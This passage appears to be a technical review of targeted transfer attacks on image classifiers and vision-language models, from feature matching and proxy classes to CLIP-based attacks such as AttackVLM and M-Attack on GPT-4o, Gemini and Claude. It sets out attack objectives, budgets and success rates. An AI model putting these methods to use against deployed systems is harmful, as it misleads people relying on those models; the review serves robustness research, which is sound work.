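| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

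A surrogate robustness level of 0.1 nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. It also brought the victim's features closer to the target's in every row. Both measures were highest with slightly robust surrogates for the convolutional victims, and at somewhat higher robustness levels for the transformers. At a level of 5, feature similarity on VGG-16 had fallen back to 0.33, and on DenseNet-121 it was 0.58, lower than with the ordinary surrogate.

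The similarities can only be compared within a row. With the ordinary surrogate, hardly any attack succeeded, yet CLIP's similarity was already 0.53, probably because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar features.

These results support a modified version of the shared-features account. Features matched on an ordinary ResNet-50 carried over poorly to most victims, and Springer and colleagues infer that attacks from ordinary surrogates rely on a few highly vulnerable features that the networks share. Slightly robust networks seem to rely on features that all the tested victims use. They suggest that very robust networks ignore fragile features that ordinary victims still depend on. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause, which is incomplete matching on the surrogate, because a more robust surrogate's features are harder to move within a fixed budget.

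The surrogate's robustness has a causal effect on the attack's success, at least for ResNet-50, because the researchers changed how the surrogate was trained and kept the attack the same. The evidence that shared features explain this effect is only correlational. Adversarial training also changes much else about a network, including its gradients, and the experiments don't isolate which change helps. The researchers also matched features only at the last layer, which was not the best layer for the Feature Distribution Attack, so their results may understate how well an ordinary surrogate's middle layers would do.

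### Following the target class through the victim's layers

To see what perturbations do inside a victim, Inkawhich and colleagues used the small classifiers from the Feature Distribution Attack as probes. They trained a set on each network's features, then defined the disruption at layer $\ell$ as the rise in the estimated probability of the target class $t$:

$$\text{disruption}_\ell = g_{\ell,t}\big(F_\ell(x')\big) - g_{\ell,t}\big(F_\ell(x)\big).$$

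In the surrogate, a high value at the attacked layer only confirms that the optimisation worked. The victim's values are more informative, because the attack never used the victim's probes. The pattern depended on which surrogate layer the attacker had chosen:

- Attacks on an early layer caused most of their disruption in early layers, and it faded further up. The images still produced many errors, so the later layers amplified the change without steering it towards the target class.
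- Attacks on the last layers, including the label-based momentum attack, disrupted the surrogate's last layers most, but often not the victim's.
- Attacks on the layer with the best transfer caused high disruption throughout both networks.

The choice of surrogate also mattered. Perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 reached a disruption of about 80 percentage points in at least one layer of the victim. Those computed on VGG-19, by far the weakest surrogate for this attack, never exceeded about 40 points.

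Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a network first builds features that suit the task and then adapts them to its own output. The best layer for an attack would be where the first stage gives way to the second. To look for that point, they ran 500 clean images through each network and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probes' scores for ten classes at every layer with the network's final scores for those classes. Agreement was low in early layers and still fairly weak at the best layer for transfer, but it rose sharply after that. At the best layer, then, the features already identified the class but were not yet adapted to the surrogate's output.

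They also counted the small attack steps needed to move an image's features into a region where the probe was 99.9% confident of another class, then subtracted the number needed to reach the same confidence in the image's own class. A large difference means the classes are well separated. DenseNet-121 generally had the largest difference and VGG-19 the smallest, which matches their ranking as surrogates.

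The evidence that weak agreement with the output makes a layer good to attack is correlational and covers only three networks. Choosing a different layer does cause the success rate to change, but the measurements cannot show that weak agreement is the reason. Relying on output information alone can hurt transfer, but other results show that it can also help, which counts against a simple version of the overfitting account. Adding a cross-entropy term on the surrogate's output improved the single-layer attack, and the logit attack transfers well using only the output.

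### Overall similarity between networks

If shared features explain transfer, attacks should transfer best between networks with similar features. A common measure of this similarity is centered kernel alignment. It calculates how similar each pair of images in a set is in one network's features, does the same for the other network, and compares the two sets of similarities. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes the result as a score between 0 and 1.

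Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, computed this score for every pair among 20 convolutional networks and compared it with the success of 14 attack variants. No attack's transfer consistently followed similarity. Some surrogates, such as AlexNet and the VGG networks, showed hints of a relationship, but ResNets showed none. A decision tree predicted the results of some attacks almost perfectly from the similarity scores and the number of layers, but most of those success rates varied by only about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also have come close.

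The study is a weak test of targeted transfer. Targeted projected gradient descent succeeded 75% of the time and the untargeted version 46%. That makes little sense if a targeted success requires the chosen label, so the success measure probably counted something else. The similarity scores also ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which is narrow enough to hide all but a strong relationship.

One of its findings bears on the overfitting account. Similarity was highest in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again in some of the last ones. If the last layers were simply the most specific to each network, they should have been the least similar. But two networks can arrange clean images in much the same way and still respond differently to a small perturbation. The feature-matching test by Springer and colleagues measures that difference, which alignment scores on clean images do not.

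### Progress on the surrogate that the victim does not share

Overfitting can also happen during the optimisation, whichever layer the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. The victim models classified CIFAR-10 images from histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description that divides an image into cells and counts the edges running in each direction. The surrogate was VGG-16, and the attacks were untargeted and label-based, with a budget of 4/255 in the comparison below.

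| Model | Clean accuracy | After a one-step attack | After a ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (surrogate) | 98% | about 18% | about 1% |
| AlexNet | 90% | about 77% | about 83% |
| Edge histograms with a support vector machine | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% |
| Edge histograms with nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% |

The ten-step attack did more damage than the one-step attack on the surrogate but less on every victim, across all 40 combinations of classifier and histogram settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the longer attack exploits high-level features of VGG-16 that are lost in the conversion to edge counts, while a single large step damages the edges directly. Dong and colleagues had also found that a plain iterative attack transferred less well than a single step.

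The result also limits the shared-features account, because edge histograms are not learned, so a victim can make errors without having learned any of the surrogate's features. The perturbation only has to disturb something both models use. The experiment did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from distortion alone. The accuracies also come from single runs on images the classifiers were trained on.

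The evidence on overfitting in feature matching itself comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whichever object in an image a user points to. In *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) perturbed an image to match the embedding of one target image, with a budget of 8 out of 255. They measured success by the overlap between SAM's outlines for the perturbed and target images, where 100% means identical outlines. The overlap was 75.7% on the smallest version of SAM, which served as the surrogate, but only 26.4% and 22.8% on the two larger versions.

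They suspected that the matched features were too weak, and measured their strength by making them compete with another image. They added the perturbed image to a random photograph and computed the embedding of the mixture. Relative feature strength is

$$\cos(f_{\mathrm{adv}}, f_{\mathrm{mix}}) - \cos(f_{\mathrm{com}}, f_{\mathrm{mix}}),$$

where $f_{\mathrm{adv}}$, $f_{\mathrm{com}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{mix}}$ are the embeddings of the perturbed image, the competing photograph and the mixture. If the encoder simply added two perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 1, the longer one would score $0.95 - 0.32 = 0.63$. A clean image scores about zero on average, because it is no stronger than its competitors.

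As the attack took more steps, the embedding came closer to the target's but its relative strength fell. Other image content could then mask the target features more easily, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the features were more fragile and less likely to transfer. They then added a term to the objective that rewards relative strength, keeping the number of steps the same. The overlap rose to 29.5% and 25.9%. A version that needs less computation, using patches cropped from the clean image as competitors, reached 30.9% and 26.6%.

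That is closer to a causal test than the falling curve alone, but it doesn't isolate feature strength. Mixing in a different patch at every step also varies the surrogate's input, much like the random resizing that helps label-based attacks, and that variation could explain the gain. Momentum fits the feature-strength explanation, since it lowered both the strength and the overlap, to 22.8% and 21.0%. All three models are versions of SAM, and the improvement of about four points leaves most of the gap between surrogate and victim unexplained.

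### How much comes from moving further

The distance between two models' decision boundaries affects whether errors carry over. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found that the two boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the image. For an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary differed from it by 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 therefore went well past both. The gaps between boundaries were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how their version handled multiple classes.

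Inkawhich and colleagues tested the distance account on its own, with an untargeted attack that used no class information and only pushed the features as far as possible from those of the clean image. It generally caused more errors on VGG-19 than an attack that only lowered the probability of the original class. When DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, it also narrowly beat an attack that combined the two objectives. Much of the rise in the error rate can therefore be explained without reference to classes.

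Rewarding distance from the original features also helped the Feature Distribution Attack hit its target, so moving further is useful in a targeted attack. But the variant of that attack with the most errors did not have the most targeted successes, and on ImageNet the single-image Activation Attack gained many errors but hardly any targeted successes. These are controlled comparisons of objectives, though changing the objective alters the direction in which the features move as well as how far they move.

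The most recent measurements, by Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, compare how far the features move in the surrogate and in the victim. (Their "anchoring" keeps the attack close to natural-looking images and involves no target anchor.) They define the feature shift in each model as $1 - \cos(f_{\mathrm{clean}}, f_{\mathrm{adv}})$, and plot the shift in the surrogate, ResNet-50, against the average shift in two convolutional networks and two transformers. With a plain iterative attack, larger shifts in the surrogate were only loosely associated with larger shifts in the victims, and the victims' shifts varied a good deal.

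Two changes strengthened the relationship. One shrinks the image slightly and enlarges it again before each gradient computation, which removes fine detail. The other learns a better starting perturbation, using three slightly altered copies of the surrogate. The average error rate over twelve victim models was 15.2% for the plain attack, 20.2% with resizing, 20.0% with the learned start and 28.6% with both.

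The two changes causally affect errors, but the link between agreement and transfer is a correlation that Liu, Guo and Gao read from a plot without giving a coefficient. They also measure only how far the features move from those of the clean image. The features could move equally far in two networks, but towards aircraft in one and lorries in the other. This kind of agreement can therefore explain why both networks make errors, but not why both predict a chosen label.

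## Attacking target classes the surrogate was never trained on

In most transfer experiments, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same classes and the same images. An attacker facing a private system may have neither its training images nor its list of classes. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) found that untargeted attacks can transfer much less often when the two models share less training data, though the drop does not consistently follow the degree of overlap.

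If the victim recognises snakes but the surrogate has no output for them, a label-based targeted attack has no target score to raise. A feature-matching attack can still run, because the surrogate computes features for any image, including a photograph of a snake. The attacker can also aim at a class that the surrogate was trained on and that the victim tends to confuse with snakes, such as lizards. Either approach may fail, because a network that was never trained to recognise snakes may have learned few features that distinguish them.

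### Different training images, shared classes

In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues tested the multi-layer attack FDA(N) on models with different training sets. They built two datasets from ImageNet, A and B, with 15 broad classes each. Ten classes appear in both datasets but are built from different ImageNet categories. The "bird" class, for example, covers jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. A larger dataset, C, has 20 classes. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121. The table gives targeted success rates, and its first row is for models trained on the same data.

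| Surrogate's data | Victim's data | Momentum, label-based | One layer | Five layers | Five layers and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 21.4% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| A | B (no shared images) | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| C | All of ImageNet | 2.7% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

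Without shared images, the label-based attack lost almost half of its success rate, while the full five-layer attack lost only a fifth. The victim model mislabelled 77% of the images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 5.5% of the images would have landed in the target class, far below the 63.1% that did.

When the surrogate was trained on 1,000 narrow classes and the victim on 15 broad ones, the cross-entropy term lowered success by nine points. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two models' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide. A surrogate trained on few classes probably learns features too coarse for a victim with 1,000 classes.

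These attacks targeted only classes that both models had learned. The results therefore show that an attacker does not need the victim's images, but not that an attack can succeed when the surrogate was never trained on the target class.

### Reaching a class through a related one

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, removed the shared classes as well. The attack has four steps:

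1. Send the victim clean images from each of the surrogate's classes and record the label it gives to each. The attacker needs only the label, not the probabilities.
2. Arrange the results in a correspondence matrix. The entry $M_{c,t}$ is the share of images from the surrogate's class $c$ that the victim labels $t$.
3. For a target class $t$, choose a proxy class $c$ with a high $M_{c,t}$. If the victim labels 70 of 100 lizard photographs "snake", lizard is a promising proxy for snake.
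4. Run FDA(N) on the surrogate with the proxy as its target, and give the resulting image to the victim.

This is not a pure transfer attack because the first step queries the victim, although the queries happen only once and involve no perturbed images. The matrix looked similar for victims with different architectures, so an attacker could reuse it. Most of the strong entries were also intuitive enough to guess.

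To test the method, Inkawhich and colleagues formed 30 broad classes from five ImageNet categories each. They trained the surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 attacked together, on 15 of the classes and six victim models on the other 15. In the first test, the two sets contained related classes, such as house cats for the surrogates and big cats for the victims. The second test separated the concepts more strictly, with all the dogs in one set and all the cats in the other. Each attack ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives average targeted success rates for some of the 21 pairs they attacked, all of which had strong entries in the matrix.

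| Test | Target class | Proxy class | Momentum, label-based | FDA(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 1 | Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
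| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% |
| 2 | Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |

Only the four best pairs in the first test and the two best in the second had success rates above 40%. The dog result was scored most leniently, because hitting either of two victim classes counted as a success. Attacks targeting crabs, monkeys and mustelids (the weasel family) succeeded 14% to 25% of the time, while those targeting clothing and fungus never exceeded 9%. The published pairs cover nine of the victims' 15 classes in the first test and seven in the second. The other classes had no proxy strong enough to be listed, so these rates overstate how well the attack would do on a randomly chosen class.

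The boat attack made the victims mislabel 59.9% of images in the first test, but hardly ever as large vehicles, even though the matrix had a strong entry for that pair. This may be because the matrix records how a victim responds to a whole photograph of a boat, including the water, whereas a small perturbation adds only some of a boat's features.

The attack's success also depended on the class of the clean image. With lizard as the proxy, photographs of monkeys were classified as snakes 84% of the time and photographs of clothing 32%. No starting class was best in general, because the results varied across pairs of proxy and target classes.

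A larger test used surrogates trained on ImageNet and victims trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. FDA(N) succeeded 43.7% of the time on average for eight targets that exist in both datasets, such as shoe shops and carousels, and 26.4% for twelve targets reached through a related object. Using mountain tents as a proxy for campsites succeeded 59.5% of the time, but using geysers for hot springs succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Closeness in meaning again predicted success poorly, since using prisons for jail cells succeeded only 19.5% of the time. The label-based attack never exceeded 10.2% on any of the twenty targets, though it was the same weak ten-step version used in the earlier comparisons.

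### Generators that take a target image

TTP and TTAA need a new generator for every target class. A generator that receives an image of the target as a second input could in principle attack any class, including one it never met in training. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, built such a generator, called GAKer. A frozen surrogate without its final layer, $F$, turns the target image $x_t$ into a feature vector. Small trainable layers resize this vector and add it to the generator's own features for the clean image $x$ at every block. The generator then outputs the perturbed image $x'$. With $D$ for cosine distance, training minimises

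$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(F(x'), F(x_t)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(F(x' - x), F(x_t)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

The first term is ordinary feature matching with one image as the anchor. The second pushes the perturbation to resemble the target even without the clean image. Neither term uses a class label.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on those and the other 800, with a perturbation budget of 16. They report gains of about 14 percentage points on unknown classes and 4 on known ones. On the unknown classes, they compared GAKer only with HGN, a generator that takes a class label as input and never averaged more than 0.1% success. The 14-point gain is therefore GAKer's own average success rate, which includes attacks on the surrogates themselves. On other models, GAKer averaged about 10%.

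On the known classes, GAKer averaged 10.5 points more than HGN and 5.5 more than ESMA, another label-driven generator. In a comparison on ten classes, it averaged 3.3 points less than TTP, which used a separate generator for each class. The mean of these three differences is 4.2 points, close to the reported gain.

GAKer rarely reached unknown classes when trained on only 10 or 50 classes. On the surrogate, it reached them about 42% of the time with 200 training classes and 49.5% of the time with 500. Success varied widely among the unknown classes.

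The "unknown" classes are the 800 ImageNet classes that the generator was not trained on. The surrogate that processes the target image was trained on all 1,000, so its features were already good at recognising them. Sun and colleagues also chose each unknown class's target images from ten with relatively low classification loss, to imitate an attacker who picks clear photographs. This selection requires a classifier trained on that class.

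### Replacing the label with a two-dimensional tensor

A single feature vector or class label carries no information about where an object's parts belong. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that without this information, generators are left with incomplete target features. They distinguish the quality of the implanted features (how complete and detailed they are) from their quantity (how much of the image they cover).

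*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* first illustrates the distinction between quality and quantity with two examples. Hiding the buttons of a trench coat led ResNet-152 to classify it as a lab coat with a probability of 0.80. Adding more sea lions to an image raised the probability of "sea lion" from 0.87 to 0.99. For a broader measurement on 1,000 images, the paper's 2026 conference version defines quality as the cosine similarity between the perturbation's features and the average features of real target images, and quantity as the share of the image that strongly influences the classifier's decision.

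The resulting generator, TGAF, addresses each factor separately. For quality, the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 converts a text prompt about the target class into a 64-by-64 grid of numbers with four channels, which TGAF merges with the features of the clean image. For quantity, training blanks out random blocks of the perturbation, so the remaining parts have to carry the target's features by themselves.

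With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, replacing the grid with a one-dimensional CLIP text embedding lowered average success on six other networks from 64.3% to 60.0%. Removing the random blanking lowered it by the same amount. Both components help, but neither test varied quality or quantity while holding the other fixed. The text embedding also differs from the grid in source as well as shape.

TGAF trains with cross-entropy on the surrogate's output, and its published results cover eight target classes that it trained on, so they do not show that a generator can attack unseen classes. TGAF also uses Stable Diffusion, which has learned about those classes from captioned images.

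### Removing the victim's dataset from training

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, point out that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks used information from the dataset they were supposed to do without. Such an attack might train its generator to perturb paintings and then test it on ImageNet classifiers, but the surrogate that supplies the loss was also trained on ImageNet. Methods such as TTP also use ImageNet photographs of the target class.

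Their own generator, CD-MTA, trains on the same 200 ImageNet classes as GAKer but uses its own encoder, $E$, to read both the clean image and the target image. It therefore does not need the surrogate at attack time. It also keeps the target's features in their original positions when it merges them with those of the clean image. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\, D\big(F_\ell(x'), F_\ell(x_t)\big) + D\big(E(x'), E(x_t)\big),$$

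where $\ell$ is a middle layer whose feature map has 14 by 14 positions. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that comparing the maps position by position causes no misalignment here, because the generator can see where the target's features are and reproduce that layout.

The table gives success rates on the 800 ImageNet classes that none of the generators trained on. CGNC is a generator that takes a CLIP embedding of the class name as input.

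| Surrogate and victim | HGN | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8.9% |

Matching the middle layer worked better than matching the logits or the last feature maps, perhaps because deep layers are biased towards the classes in the surrogate's own dataset. Another test measured how often misclassified images were classified as one of the 200 training classes, although every target came from the other 800. The share was about 20% for both random noise and CD-MTA, and about 30% for the older generators, GAKer and CGNC, which had partly learned to push images towards the training classes whatever the target.

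The 800-class test doesn't fully isolate the generator from the target classes, because CD-MTA's surrogate had learned all 1,000 classes and its features shaped the generator's training. A fairer test uses victim models trained on other datasets, with a target image that the attacker takes from the evaluation set. The next table shows results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The "Target ignored" column gives what the average success rate would be if the victim's output were unrelated to the chosen target.

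| Victim's dataset | Target ignored | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 aircraft models | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| 196 car models | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10, ten kinds of object | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 10.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

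The success rates for birds, aircraft and cars are low, but about 13 to 18 times what would be expected if the target had no effect on the victim's output. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the rates alone are not clear evidence that the attack controls the label. A rate can fall below 10% because an image that keeps its correct label never counts as a success.

These datasets also differ in how much they overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet has many classes of birds and several of aircraft and cars, so the surrogate had been trained on related classes, though not on most of the exact ones. ImageNet has no classes for digits, so house numbers are the strongest evidence that an attack can work when the surrogate was never trained on the target class. The success rate on house numbers was 15.7% to 19.3%, depending on the surrogate. CD-MTA therefore needs no label for the target, but its success rate falls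 steeply when the surrogate has not been trained on the target class.

### Encoders trained without labels

An encoder can learn about a class without being given its label. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked encoders trained on CIFAR-10 images with ten methods, most of which use no labels. The victim model's owner downloads one of these encoders and adds a classifier for a task that the attacker does not know. The attacker downloads the same encoder, picks one "threat image" as the anchor, and trains a generator to perturb images so that their features all match those of the threat image.

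Average success ranged from 60.8% to nearly 100%, depending on the attacker's images and the victim's task. An attack that did nothing would score about 6% to 10%, because some test images already belong to the target class.

These rates show that the attack needs no class labels, but they are weak evidence of transfer, because the attacker has the victim's exact encoder. If an adversarial image's features match the threat image's, any classifier on top of the encoder will give both the same label. The encoder had also seen CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which overlap with the later tasks. The 60.8% success rate came from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 images and tested on ANIMALS10, a dataset of ten kinds of animal. Training the generator on ANIMALS10 images raised success on the same task to 97.7%, so knowing what the victim's images look like still helped.

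## Matching embeddings to mislead vision-language models

A vision-language model responds to an image and a question with free-form text, so an attacker who wants a particular reply has no class score to raise. The attacker can instead choose a sentence or picture that expresses the desired reply and use its embedding as the anchor. The attack works if, for example, the model describes a photograph of a panda as showing a dog while a person still sees a panda.

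### Encoders that place images and texts in one space

In most vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small connecting network converts them into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply. The language model gets information about the picture only from the encoder, so an attacker who controls the encoder's output controls much of the reply. Developers often reuse an existing image encoder, commonly CLIP.

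Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that came with them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs are vectors in one shared space. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$ and $g(c)$ that of text $c$, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ images and their texts, training minimises

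$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot g(c_j)/\tau\big)}$$

together with a second loss that swaps the roles of images and texts. Training thus raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The temperature $\tau$ ended at 1/100. At that value, a text whose similarity to an image is only 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5$, or about 148, times its probability. Real pairs therefore need not be very close, as long as mismatched pairs are slightly further apart.

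CLIP is a convenient surrogate because its weights are public, it can embed any sentence, and its training covered far more subjects than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The victim model may also contain a CLIP encoder or a closely related one, although the developers of commercial models do not disclose this.

### Matching a sentence or a picture of it

The attack now called AttackVLM comes from Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They compared two objectives. For a target sentence $c_t$, the first pulls the image towards the sentence's embedding:

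$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')\cdot g(c_t) .$$

The second uses a text-to-image generator $h$, such as Stable Diffusion, to draw a picture of the sentence, and pulls the image towards the picture's embedding:

$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')\cdot f\big(h(c_t)\big) .$$

Both use a budget of 8 out of 255 and run for 100 steps. The clean images came from ImageNet, and the target sentences were random captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs.

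Zhao and colleagues asked six open models "what is the content of this image?" and used five CLIP text encoders to measure how similar each reply was to the target sentence. The table gives the average of the five scores. The clean-image column gives the similarity without an attack.

| Victim | Clean image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
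| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image matching did better than text matching on all six victims, but its lead varied widely. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, neither objective raised the score by more than 0.015 over the clean image, so there was hardly any transfer to compare. BLIP and BLIP-2 have the same text-matching score for each of the five encoders, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

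The last column combines transfer with queries to the victim model. The attacker starts from the image-matching result, adds small random changes, and uses the victim's replies to estimate a gradient, with 100 queries per estimate. These queries account for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA and Img2Prompt.

In the published conversations, MiniGPT-4 kept answering follow-up questions as if the image showed the target scene, for example "A robot is playing in the field". *Chain of Attack* (2024) tested captioning models and two sizes of LLaVA. It found that larger models were harder to attack, and that getting an unrelated reply from them was much easier than getting the target one. Untargeted attacks are also easier than targeted ones against classifiers.

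### Why a picture made the better anchor

Text matching did worse than image matching on every victim model, even though it did far better on the surrogate. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the average similarity to the target sentence was 0.14 for an unrelated photograph and 0.31 for the picture generated by Stable Diffusion. Image matching reached 0.30 and text matching reached 0.57. Zhao and colleagues interpreted these results together as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate.

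The layout of CLIP's embedding space suggests what the overfitting might consist of. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP. The image embeddings lay in one region and the text embeddings in another, a separation they called the modality gap. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1.

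Pulling an image's embedding towards a text embedding therefore moves it out of the region where image embeddings lie. The surrogate's similarity score rises, but the victim's language model learned to interpret embeddings of real images, and it may not interpret this one as the target sentence. The embedding of a drawn picture lies among other image embeddings, so an attack that approaches it stays in that region. This explanation fits the scores, but it is inferred from two separate studies. Closing the gap between image and text embeddings in the surrogate and running both attacks again would test it directly.

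Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues argued that random starting weights confine each encoder's outputs to a separate narrow cone, and that training keeps the cones apart. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that the gap appears even if training starts without one, and that only a few embedding dimensions drive it. Other explanations listed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) include mismatched training pairs, the temperature parameter and too little training. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the mechanism remains unclear.

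Most later attacks match images, but some combine image and text anchors. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the target text along with several generated pictures.

### Random crops and several encoders

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, began by examining attacks that had failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. The models often gave vague replies to them, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Vague replies made up 6% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack and the model.

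Their own attack, M-Attack, makes the perturbation carry the target's content in many parts of the image. At each step, it cuts out a random region covering between half and all of the attacked image and enlarges it to full size. It then compares this region with the target image $x_t$, or with a random region of it, in $m$ encoders:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x')\big),\, f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

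Each step of the attack uses a different region of the image, so a perturbation that works only on the complete image gains little. Li and colleagues used three CLIP encoders, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Smaller patches gave perturbations with finer detail, and larger ones preserved the overall shape. The attack ran for 300 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

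The tests, published in March 2025, used 100 images and judged success in two ways. In the first, the victim model described both the attacked image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.3 counting as success. In the second, people listed keywords for each target image, and GPT-4o checked how many the victim model's description matched.

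| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
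| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The success rates above 90% in the paper's title depend on the loosest measure. GPT-4o's descriptions usually mentioned something from the target image but seldom covered all of it. The success rates also depend on the perturbation budget. On the loosest measure, a budget of 8/255 gave 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5, while a budget of 4/255 gave 26%, 11% and 1%.

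Models that reason before they reply were no harder to fool than models that don't. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning works only on text and both kinds of model have similar image-processing components. An attack that makes the encoder represent a panda as a dog would therefore also mislead the reasoning that follows.

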